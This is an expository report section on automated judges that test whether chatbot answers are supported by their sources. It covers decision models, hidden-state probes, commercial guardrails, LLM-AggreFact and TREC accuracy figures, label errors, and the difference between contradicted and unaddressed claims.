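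The thinking mode seems more useful for explaining verdicts than for improving them. IBM (2026) reports that version 4.1, released in April 2026, averaged 76.0 per cent balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact without thinking and 76.4 per cent with it. The model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, describes groundedness as "maintained" from earlier releases. The improvements over version 3.3 were in other tasks, such as spotting faulty calls to software tools, where balanced accuracy rose from 74 to 79 per cent.

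IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and speed are acceptable. It has trained and tested them only in English. Another built-in criterion, "evasiveness", covers answers that avoid engaging without giving a sufficient reason. Checking for both groundedness and evasiveness requires running the model twice, with a different definition each time.

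### Decision models

Granite Guardian generates its verdict as text, whereas a *decision model* returns a probability for each possible answer to a question without generating any text. A developer sends the model a document and one or more *typed questions*, which are questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The answers can be yes or no, named options, or levels on a scale. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the company TypeSafe released the first prominent decision model, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. OpenAI's Decisions API and several open models soon followed.

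A developer can check a claim by supplying the source as the document and asking whether it supports the claim. A choice question could offer all three relations, "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore uses two decision models in this way and calls a slower general model unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence.

Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, describes two ways to build a decision model. Beveridge-Large-C, with 398 million parameters, is an encoder, a type of network that turns a text into numerical representations instead of continuing it. It reads the document with up to 15 questions and answers them all in one pass, so comparing all the facts of a *MiniCheck* biography with one document would take two or three passes instead of 26 to 41. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because Jothi trained and tested the model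 with at most five questions at a time, and the questions and document have to share 4,096 tokens.

The same model also has a component for exact comparisons. A parser finds the amounts, dates and other numbers in the text, and fixed rules work out facts such as whether a total exceeds a limit. For a yes/no question with one relevant fact, the model combines this result with its own reading as follows:

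P(yes) = a₀ σ(b) + a₁ σ(b + w(2β − 1)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *b* is the model's own score for "yes". β is 1 if the rules return "yes" and 0 if they return "no", and *w* sets the strength of that result. The weights a₀ and a₁ add up to 1 and determine how much the answer depends on the rules. In Jothi's example, *b* is 0.4, which alone would give a probability of 0.60. If the rules return "yes", with *w* = 2 and a₁ = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.85. This could help with claims about prices and deadlines, where a language model may misread a number.

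Beveridge-Pro-C is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, a general model from Google with 26 billion parameters. It lists the possible answers as lettered options and compares the probabilities of those letters at the point where the answer would begin. Granite Guardian computes its probability in a similar way, but Beveridge-Pro-C never writes the letter, and it divides all the probability among the listed options. It needs a separate pass for each question.

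The main attraction of decision models is *calibration*. A judge is calibrated if, among all the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are right. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, nothing in the ordinary training of a language model requires this. Some decision models make it an explicit goal. The open model Laya, for example, learns partly from rewards that are highest on average when the stated probability matches the true frequency. One such reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If 70 per cent of a certain kind of claim are supported and the model reports probability *p* for "supported", its average reward is

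0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p).

This is highest at *p* = 0.7, where it is −0.61. An overconfident report of 0.9 would earn −0.76.

On Jothi's own benchmark of invoices, security logs and customer tickets, Beveridge-Large-C answered 93.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 91.1 per cent for the best of five general language models. If a developer let it decide only the cases in which it was most confident, it could handle 76 per cent of all cases with 95 per cent accuracy. None of the general models could handle any at that accuracy. But Jothi asked those models to write their probabilities as text, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so they could probably do better. Jothi also built the generator that produced the test documents, and part of Beveridge-Large-C's training data came from another generator of operations documents. These results do not show how well the model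 checks claims against a source.

Decision models can also be badly calibrated without any visible sign. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested 13 systems on questions with known probabilities. In one, a bag holds 12 red tokens out of 20, so the chance of drawing red is 0.6. They counted a decision as wrong if the model's probability and the true one fell on different sides of a threshold. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases on yes/no questions, but in 16.5 per cent when it chose between several options. A rule that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability was wrong in 13.9 per cent. Three of the 13 systems did worse than that rule on both types of question.

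In claim checking, therefore, asking "Is the claim supported?" may produce a different probability of support from asking for a choice between three relations. There is no general fix. Zhou and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice probabilities with the yes/no ones, scaled to add up to 1. This reduced the error for 10 of the 13 systems on the bags of tokens, but increased it for 5 systems on ChaosNLI, a set of NLI examples each labelled by 100 people. One hosted system, d1-ultra, did better with yes/no questions in its first run on the bags and with multiple choice in another run about 11 days later, although its name had not changed.

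If a developer offers only "supported" and "contradicted", the model has to divide its probability between them even when the source doesn't address the claim. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a decision component should be able to report that none of the options applies. Input length is another constraint. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), Laya judged whether an answer was correct from the same material as a prompted judge, but it can read only 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a short passage but far too little for a hospital record.

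### Reading a model's hidden states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which it recomputes at every layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict something, such as whether a source supports an answer. Earlier probes for unsupported answers used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they couldn't check answers from models available only as an online service, whose hidden states aren't accessible.

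Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use a separate model, which they call the observer. It reads the source, the question and the finished answer in one pass and writes nothing. They take the hidden states from a layer near the middle of the network, average them over the tokens of the answer, and compress the result to 512 numbers. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, turns these into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported:

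P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b).

Here **x** stands for the 512 numbers. Training on 15,090 annotated answers from RAGTruth sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared this with asking the observer directly. They gave the same four models the same text, asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

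| Method | AUROC on 2,700 RAGTruth answers |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer directly | 0.418 to 0.728 |
| Probe on the observer's hidden states | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect (large version) | 0.864 |

The probe was ahead by at least 0.166 for every model. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information that the model's stated verdict leaves out. This is plausible, but the probe had another advantage: it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the models questioned directly were given none. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same annotations but returns ordinary predictions about words, came within 0.03 of the best probe, so training probably accounts for much of the gap.

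The direct question was also a single prompt, not adjusted for any of the models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues treat the results for direct questions as a lower bound. The observers had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how a much larger judge would do.

A probe takes 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre processor, depending on the observer. It returns one probability for the whole answer and doesn't show where the error is. Combining it with LettuceDetect, which marks the words that contain the error, raised AUROC to 0.924. Each new observer needs a new probe, and loading the observer with a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

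On a second benchmark, HaluEval, AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Within RAGTruth, the cut-off of 0.5 worked poorly for the two OpenAI models, whose answers contained unsupported material only about 10 per cent of the time. The probe's F1 on those answers was about 0.40, compared with 0.763 over all the answers. A team whose model rarely produces unsupported material would need to set its own cut-off.

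### What deployed guards take in and return

Many developers use checking models only inside a *guardrail*, a service or software library that screens a chatbot's answers. Three widely available guardrails have documentation describing their inputs and outputs: AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* (for Amazon Bedrock), OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, and NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* (for the NeMo Guardrails library).

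| Guardrail | Takes in | Returns | Acts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Source, user's question, answer | A grounding score and a relevance score | Either score is below its threshold, which can be 0 to 0.99 |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Answer and a searchable collection of documents | A flag and a confidence score; optionally reasons and the statements at fault | Confidence that the answer is at fault reaches the threshold; 0.7 is the suggested start |
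| NVIDIA NeMo | Retrieved passages and answer | A score from 0 to 1, based on a yes/no verdict | The score is below 0.5 |

Bedrock and OpenAI's tool score answers in opposite directions. In Bedrock a high score means that the source supports the answer, so raising the threshold blocks more answers, whereas in OpenAI's tool it means that the answer is probably at fault, so raising the threshold flags fewer. A team that switched between them and kept its threshold of 0.7 would be applying a quite different rule. In NeMo's basic check, a prompted model answers yes or no, and the library converts that to a number only to match the output format of other checkers, so changing the threshold would make little difference. NeMo can also use AlignScore or Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations in RAG answers.

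Bedrock has a relevance score because an answer can be faithful to the source without answering the question. In AWS's example, the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. The answer "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. Bedrock accepts sources of up to 100,000 characters and answers of up to 5,000.

Bedrock also lets developers choose how much inference to allow. In the default Classic tier, anything the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. If the return policy allows 30 days, a chatbot that tells a customer "Good news, you can still return the shoes you bought last week" could lose points for saying "Good news" and for inferring that last week falls within the 30 days. The Standard tier is meant for answers that include reasoning or conversation. The same answer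 can get different scores in the two tiers, so AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds if they switch.

OpenAI's tool differs from Bedrock and NeMo mainly in that it runs a new search through the document collection, while they check an answer against material supplied with it, usually the passages the chatbot used. The new search may find support that the chatbot was never given, or miss the passage the answer was based on. OpenAI tested the tool on 300 statements about company filings. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC fell from 0.914 for a 1-megabyte collection to 0.802 for a 105-megabyte one. OpenAI attributes such declines to the irrelevant documents that the search retrieves from larger collections.

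The search and the general-purpose judge also make the check slow. With the default model and a 3-megabyte collection, half of the checks took more than 7 seconds and one in twenty took more than 43. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds. Developers can switch off the written reasons, which cuts the median time by 40 per cent on average. But this also removes the type of error, such as "factual_error" or "unsupported_claim", and the list of statements at fault, so the result shows only that something in the answer may be wrong.

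The tools also behave differently when the judge fails to return a usable verdict. If the model behind OpenAI's check produces malformed output, the tool reports an error but leaves the answer unflagged, with a confidence of 0. A chatbot that looks only at the flag would send the answer to the customer unchecked. If the model behind NeMo's check runs out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, as models that reason at length can, the score is 0 and the library blocks the answer. NVIDIA advises developers to allow enough tokens for both the reasoning and the verdict, or the guardrail could block answers that the source fully supports.

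## How often are the judges right?

In November 2026, the best judges had a balanced accuracy of about 79 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with *MiniCheck*. That figure is an average over very different kinds of text, and it depends on human labels that are sometimes wrong.

### The benchmark and its leaderboard

The LLM-AggreFact test set contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label, supported or unsupported. *MiniCheck* brought together ten of the datasets in 2024, and the benchmark's maintainers later added RAGTruth, as they explain in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Models wrote the claims in every dataset except WiCE, which uses sentences from Wikipedia, and nobody inserted errors on purpose in any of them.

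A judge's overall score is the plain mean of its eleven balanced accuracies:

score = (1/11) × Σ (k_i + c_i)/2,

where k_i and c_i are its keep rate and catch rate on dataset *i*. RAGTruth, with 16,371 claims, therefore counts no more than WiCE, with 358.

When Hobbs and Hinson recorded the leaderboard on 15 November 2026, decision models held the top five places: Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max (79.5), Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.0 (78.7 each), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5). Hobbs and Hinson's own GauntletScore, which combines several models, got 79.5 in their test.

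| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Balanced accuracy of the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 89.0–91.6 |
| RAGTruth | RAG answers | 16,371 | 87.0–90.5 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 87.9–89.2 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 82.7–87.1 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 79.9–83.7 |
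| FactCheck-GPT | Answers matched with documents afterwards | 1,566 | 77.0–80.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 75.8–78.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 75.5–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Longer news summaries | 558 | 63.9–67.6 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 3,702 | 59.0–60.6 |

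The top five differ by at most 4.4 points on any dataset, but each scores about 30 points higher on REVEAL than on ExpertQA. A team choosing among them would learn more from testing them on its own kind of text than from their leaderboard ranking.

Scores have risen slowly. GPT-4 averaged 75.3 on the original ten datasets in 2024, and nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4 on the same ten. Its published score is higher because it also includes RAGTruth, one of the easier datasets. A three-point gain is small for a period in which language models improved greatly at most other tasks. Errors in the labels may be holding the scores down.

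### Supported claims kept, unsupported claims caught

Hobbs and Hinson also published keep and catch rates for two commercial decision models, which they call Readers A and B, when each was used alone. Each model read every claim once with the claim's whole document, and a probability of 0.5 or more counted as "supported".

| Dataset | Supported / unsupported claims | Keep rate, A and B (%) | Catch rate, A and B (%) |
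|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 400 / 1,310 | 95.2, 97.8 | 80.8, 83.8 |
| RAGTruth | 15,102 / 1,269 | 92.7, 92.5 | 78.9, 83.3 |
| LFQA | 1,121 / 790 | 94.6, 93.4 | 75.2, 80.9 |
| WiCE | 111 / 247 | 88.3, 86.5 | 83.4, 76.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 622 / 150 | 97.3, 97.3 | 64.7, 60.7 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 376 / 1,190 | 78.7, 71.3 | 83.9, 89.2 |
| ClaimVerify | 789 / 299 | 91.9, 90.6 | 55.2, 58.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 285 / 273 | 76.5, 84.9 | 75.1, 62.3 |
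| TofuEval-MediaS | 554 / 172 | 97.7, 96.9 | 47.1, 43.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 501 / 57 | 97.4, 98.2 | 36.8, 33.3 |
| ExpertQA | 2,971 / 731 | 70.1, 63.2 | 51.3, 57.3 |
| Mean of the eleven rates | | 89.1, 88.4 | 66.6, 66.3 |

On average, the two models kept about 89 per cent of supported claims but caught only about 66 per cent of unsupported ones. If either model were the only safeguard, a third of the unsupported claims would reach the reader, rising to two thirds on the longer news summaries. Those summaries have one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, among several correct sentences.

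A judge's rejections are more likely to be right when unsupported claims are common. On RAGTruth, Reader A had a balanced accuracy of 85.8 per cent. It caught about 1,000 of the 1,269 unsupported claims but also rejected about 1,100 supported ones, so more than half of its rejections were wrong by the human labels. On WiCE, its balanced accuracy was the same, but 94 per cent of its rejections were right because most WiCE claims are unsupported. In a product whose answers are mostly faithful, the share of wrong rejections from a judge like this would be closer to that on RAGTruth.

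Raising the cut-off above 0.5 catches more errors but also rejects more supported claims. LLM-AggreFact recommends trying a separate cut-off for each kind of text, but reports that this improves balanced accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all for the strongest general models.

### How reliable are the labels?

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from fourteen datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three more model-based checks tested whether its explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Two people from the research team then read each of the 344 examples that remained.

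They decided that the human label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. So when a model disagreed with the label and gave a plausible reason, it was clearly wrong only about one time in five.

Many ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may assume. One news summary is supported only if the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In other cases, the document gives a surname and the claim gives the full name, or the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. The most common cause of ambiguity was missing or indirect information in the document (38 per cent), followed by wording with more than one reading (30 per cent).

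"Unsupported" labels were less reliable than "supported" ones. After the corrections and removals, unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897. The change was largest in the two datasets with the lowest scores, AggreFact-CNN (from 47 unsupported examples to 21) and ExpertQA (from 50 to 29).

Wrong labels of this kind lower the measured catch rate of even a good judge. Let *u* be the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong and *s* the share of "supported" labels that are wrong. If a judge's true rates are *k* and *c*, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, then

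measured catch rate = (1 − u) × c + u × (1 − k),
measured keep rate = (1 − s) × k + s × (1 − c).

Suppose a judge correctly keeps 95 per cent of supported claims and catches 80 per cent of unsupported ones. If 30 per cent of the claims labelled unsupported are actually supported (*u* = 0.30), and 2 per cent of those labelled supported are actually unsupported (*s* = 0.02), its measured catch rate is 57.5 per cent and its balanced accuracy falls from 87.5 to 75.5 per cent. A perfect judge would score 84 per cent. Bad labels could therefore explain some of the low catch rates on news summaries, but probably not all of them, because GauntletScore caught 12 more of the unsupported claims in those summaries than Reader A did and kept nearly as many of the supported ones.

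Every model that Seo and colleagues compared scored higher with the corrected labels. They used macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.0 to 86.0. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and fell from second place to fifth.

These gains probably overstate the problem. Seo and colleagues changed or removed only examples where a strong model's answer differed from the label, so the scores of similar models were bound to rise. They left the four screening models out of the comparison, but o1 and Claude probably give many of the same answers as those models. The people who reviewed the labels also read the model's argument first, which may have swayed them. On the other hand, the method could not find a wrong label that matched all four models' answers.

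Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure, 16 per cent wrong or ambiguous, to the full datasets. The true share could be higher, because before the review they discarded about 42 per cent of the examples for having claims too vague to check alone, and many such claims remain in the full benchmark. It could also be lower, because they balanced the two labels, which gave the less reliable "unsupported" ones more weight than they have in most of the datasets.

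RAGTruth has the opposite problem, since its annotators missed many errors. Yu and colleagues relabelled its test answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators. A separate relabelling of the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Finding one of the missed errors counts as a false alarm, so some of Reader A's 1,100 false alarms on RAGTruth may have been correct.

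Annotators still make mistakes after training. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a new RAG benchmark whose annotators chose among four labels for each sentence. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89 per cent of the time, so the benchmark takes a majority vote. These figures aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracy on two labels, but they suggest that a single trained annotator may be no more reliable than the best judges.

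### Small samples and public labels

Some of the eleven datasets are so small that a single claim can change the ranking. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so correctly rejecting one more raises a judge's catch rate there by 1.75 points and its overall score by 0.08, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. In RAGTruth, one supported claim changes the overall score by only 0.0003 points.

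The leaderboard shows no margins of error. Hobbs and Hinson estimated one for GauntletScore by repeatedly resampling the test claims. The 95 per cent interval was 78.5 to 80.5. The top five published systems all score within that range, so their order means little. A comparison is more precise when both systems judge the same claims, because both then get the same hard cases. Compared this way, GauntletScore led Reader A by 1.66 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 2.53. Even with this method, a lead of half a point could not have been distinguished from chance.

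The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training. Hobbs and Hinson fixed their rules before the test, and GauntletScore did about as well on the test claims (79.5) as on a fresh batch of development claims (79.3). This is good evidence that they did not fit their rules to the test set. But the similar scores don't show whether the commercial models inside GauntletScore had seen the test labels, because the development labels are public too.

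### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC 2024

A more direct way to compare a judge with people is to have both label the same new answers. The largest such study of support comes from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 RAG track asked research teams to build systems that answer open-ended questions from web passages and cite a passage for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged support in 45 submissions across 36 topics.

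Assessors and model each read one sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose one of three labels:

- *Full support*: the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- *Partial support*: the passage supports some of it.
- *No support*: the passage supports none of it.

The scale has no label for contradictions. GPT-4o gave only a label, without reasons.

The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, with 6,742 sentences and passages. On the other 14 topics, with 4,165, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The shorter conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), shows how often each pair of labels occurred. Each cell below gives the percentage when assessors worked from scratch, followed by the percentage when they saw GPT-4o's label first.

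| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 / 15.9 | 15.1 / 8.5 | 5.9 / 6.3 |
| Partial | 2.8 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 18.7 | 9.8 / 5.4 |
| Full | 1.5 / 1.3 | 8.9 / 4.7 | 30.4 / 37.5 |

When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label in 56 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Calculated from the percentages in the table, kappa is about 0.33. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, choosing a higher level of support in 31 per cent of cases and a lower level in 13 per cent.

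Part of the disagreement comes from having three labels. If we merge the two labels other than full support into "unsupported" and treat the assessors' labels as correct, GPT-4o correctly identifies 75 per cent of supported sentences and 73 per cent of unsupported ones. That gives a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent, close to GPT-4's 75.3 per cent on LLM-AggreFact.

### Why seeing the judge's label may inflate agreement

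When the assessors saw GPT-4o's label, exact agreement rose to 72 per cent and the implied kappa rose to about 0.57. But the assessors were no longer independent of the model. An assessor who was unsure between "partial" and "full" could leave the suggested label in place, and the study would count this as agreement.

The table fits this explanation. Disagreements between neighbouring labels became much rarer. For example, cases in which GPT-4o chose "partial" and the assessor chose "none" fell from 15.1 to 8.5 per cent. But cases in which GPT-4o chose "full" and the assessor chose "none" stayed about the same (5.9 and 6.3 per cent). The assessors apparently still overruled what they saw as clear mistakes, but accepted the model's label in borderline cases.

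The label may also have helped some assessors notice support they would have missed, so part of the increase may be a real improvement. The study can't separate the two effects, because nobody judged the same sentences both with and without the label. The two sets also covered different topics, but this probably explains little of the increase, because GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in both. The 56 per cent is the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and an assessor agree when they judge independently.

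### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| How the assessor had worked | New judge agreed with GPT-4o | New judge agreed with the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| Seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, the new judge chose the third label. Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Other assessors accepted sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew the facts.

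Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. The re-judging supports only the narrower conclusion that when GPT-4o disagrees with an assessor, we can't safely assume GPT-4o is wrong. One person did the re-judging, and that person's labels also differed from GPT-4o's in about half the cases. It covered only cases where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, so it couldn't reveal mistakes they shared.

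A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the new human judge did. On the topics that assessors had judged from scratch, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the human. Two models can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes, so this agreement is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than the human's verdicts are.

### Ranking systems instead of checking sentences

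GPT-4o did much better at ranking the submissions than at labelling single sentences. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. *Weighted precision* is the total weight divided by the number of citations judged, and *weighted recall* is the same total divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

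Kendall's tau measures how closely GPT-4o's rankings match the assessors'. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the topics judged from scratch, tau for weighted precision was 0.88 across the submissions, so GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94 per cent of pairs of submissions in the same order. For single answers, tau was only 0.47. Many errors cancel out over hundreds of sentences, and leniency doesn't change a ranking if it raises every system's score equally. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare systems but still be unreliable at deciding whether a particular sentence is supported.

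TREC's 2025 RAG track moved to longer questions with several parts. It drew more than 150 submissions and again included a check of each sentence against its cited document (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, built a test for judges from answers in three TREC 2025 tracks. The judges run before the human labels come out, which addresses the problem of public labels. In the first results, two general models that rated the relevance of answers had a tau of about 0.5 with the RAG track's official ranking, compared with 0.26 for a simple formula based on word overlap and length. But on DRAGUN, a track about judging the trustworthiness of news, the formula reached 0.53 and the models 0.40 and 0.43.

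A judge with more specific instructions can do much better on DRAGUN. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes one that follows the human assessors' scoring rubrics. Its tau with the human ranking was 0.87 for reports and 0.68 for lists of questions. The rubric scores measure whether an answer covers the right points, not whether a source supports it.

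Only one of the Auto-Judge experiments tested support directly, and it compared two models rather than a model with people. On RAGTIME, the third track, Llama 3.1 70B decided whether each cited document supported its sentence. The official support scores came from Llama 3.3 70B. Tau between the two rankings was 0.47, so they ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of version and to a different way of combining the verdicts. If so, even closely related judges can rank systems noticeably differently.

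## Can a judge tell a contradiction from a source that is silent?

LLM-AggreFact and the TREC study can't show whether a judge can tell a contradiction from a silent source, because neither has a separate label for contradictions. A judge could do well on both while regularly mistaking missing information for a contradiction.

### What two labels hide

A claim that contradicts the source misreports it, but a claim the source doesn't address may still be true. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show how much a result can depend on this difference. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then looked up the subjects of 1,000 randomly chosen articles in Wikipedia, which covered 567. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each of those 567 articles and compared them with the Wikipedia page. It labelled each claim "supported",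 "refuted" (contradicted) or "insufficient" (not addressed).

GPT-5 mini's new subjects came from links in its own earlier articles, so subjects many links from the start tend to be more obscure. Saeed and Razniewski also took separate samples at each distance from the start.

| Articles | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Two links from the start | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
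| Six links from the start | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Between two links and six, the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support rose from about 15 to 44 per cent. Nearly all of the rise was in claims it doesn't address, while contradictions stayed at about 1 per cent. Without separate labels for unaddressed and contradicted claims, the model would seem to make far more mistakes on obscure subjects.

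Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the problem is Wikipedia's coverage, not hallucination. The labels don't establish that. If the model invented details about obscure subjects, Wikipedia would usually contain nothing to contradict them, so the table would look the same.

### When merging is reasonable

Either kind of claim breaks a promise to answer only from the source, so a tool that merely blocks sentences can treat them alike.

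Contradictions can also be too rare to measure. *MiniCheck* dropped the class for this reason, and a newer medical study found even fewer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 language models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and back each claim with word-for-word quotations. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled only 2 of 7,049 claims as contradicted by their quotations. Two other judges labeled 6 and 11. These are too few cases to estimate how often a judge catches a contradiction.

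But these numbers are low partly because the judges compared each claim with a quotation the model had picked to support it, and such a quotation will seldom contradict the claim. A whole document contains many more statements that could.

The two errors also tend to have different causes. A contradiction suggests that the model misread the source, while an unaddressed claim suggests that the model added something from memory or that the judge didn't receive the passage the claim came from. A developer who sees only "unsupported" can't tell whether to work on the model or on the search step. Some scores penalise only contradictions, so they can't be calculated if the judge labels claims only as "supported" or "unsupported".

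### RAGTruth's four error types

Contradictions are rare in some datasets but not in *RAGTruth*. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the faulty words in 17,790 answers from six models and sort each marked passage into one of four types, illustrated here with the shop that accepts returns within 30 days.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly opposes the source, often with a wrong name or number | "You have 60 days to return an item." |
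| Subtle conflict | Changes the meaning, often with a term of different severity | "The shop prefers returns within 30 days." |
| Evident baseless information | Adds an invented detail | "Refunds arrive in five days." |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference, an opinion or a common norm | "The shop is generous about returns." |

RAGTruth's annotators marked at least one error in 43.1 per cent of the answers. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) gives character counts for two of the three tasks. By those counts, conflicts make up about 7 per cent of the faulty text in question answering but 34 per cent in news summaries. Both shares are uncertain because the annotators missed many errors. Even so, a summary checker that ignored contradictions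 would miss a large part of the faulty text.

Niu and colleagues added two further marks for disputed cases. One is for baseless details that may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. The other is for claims drawn from empty fields in a business record, as when a model writes that a restaurant has no outdoor seating because that field is empty. They count such claims as baseless information, because an empty field doesn't mean "no".

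The types can be hard to tell apart. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy for good pictures, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. An answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators called this an evident conflict, but the answer only changed "good" to "best", and a lenient reader might have accepted it.

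### Which type is easier to detect?

Whether a judge can tell them apart depends on its method. Yamada and Arase trained a small model to guess each word of an answer from the source and mark a word as unsupported if it finds no good match there. This works for invented details but less well for contradictions, which usually repeat most of the source's wording. In one answer, a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws that, according to the source, it opposed. The surrounding text was so similar to the source that the model did not mark "urged" as unsupported.

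*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an entailment model that compares answers with the source. Two methods that also use repeated answers from the same model did better on evident conflicts. But Bouke found no difference between the types with a detector that measures how much less probable a sentence becomes when the source is removed from a language model's input.

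| Method | Measure | Baseless information | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Arase's word matching | Share of faulty text caught | 75.8% evident, 82.9% subtle | 15.8% evident, 18.3% subtle |
| Entailment model | AUROC | 0.806 subtle | 0.666 evident |
| Bouke's probability comparison | AUROC | 0.770 | 0.777 evident |

Results also vary by task. The detector in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) was better at finding conflicts in descriptions written from business records, but better at finding baseless information in summaries and answers to questions.

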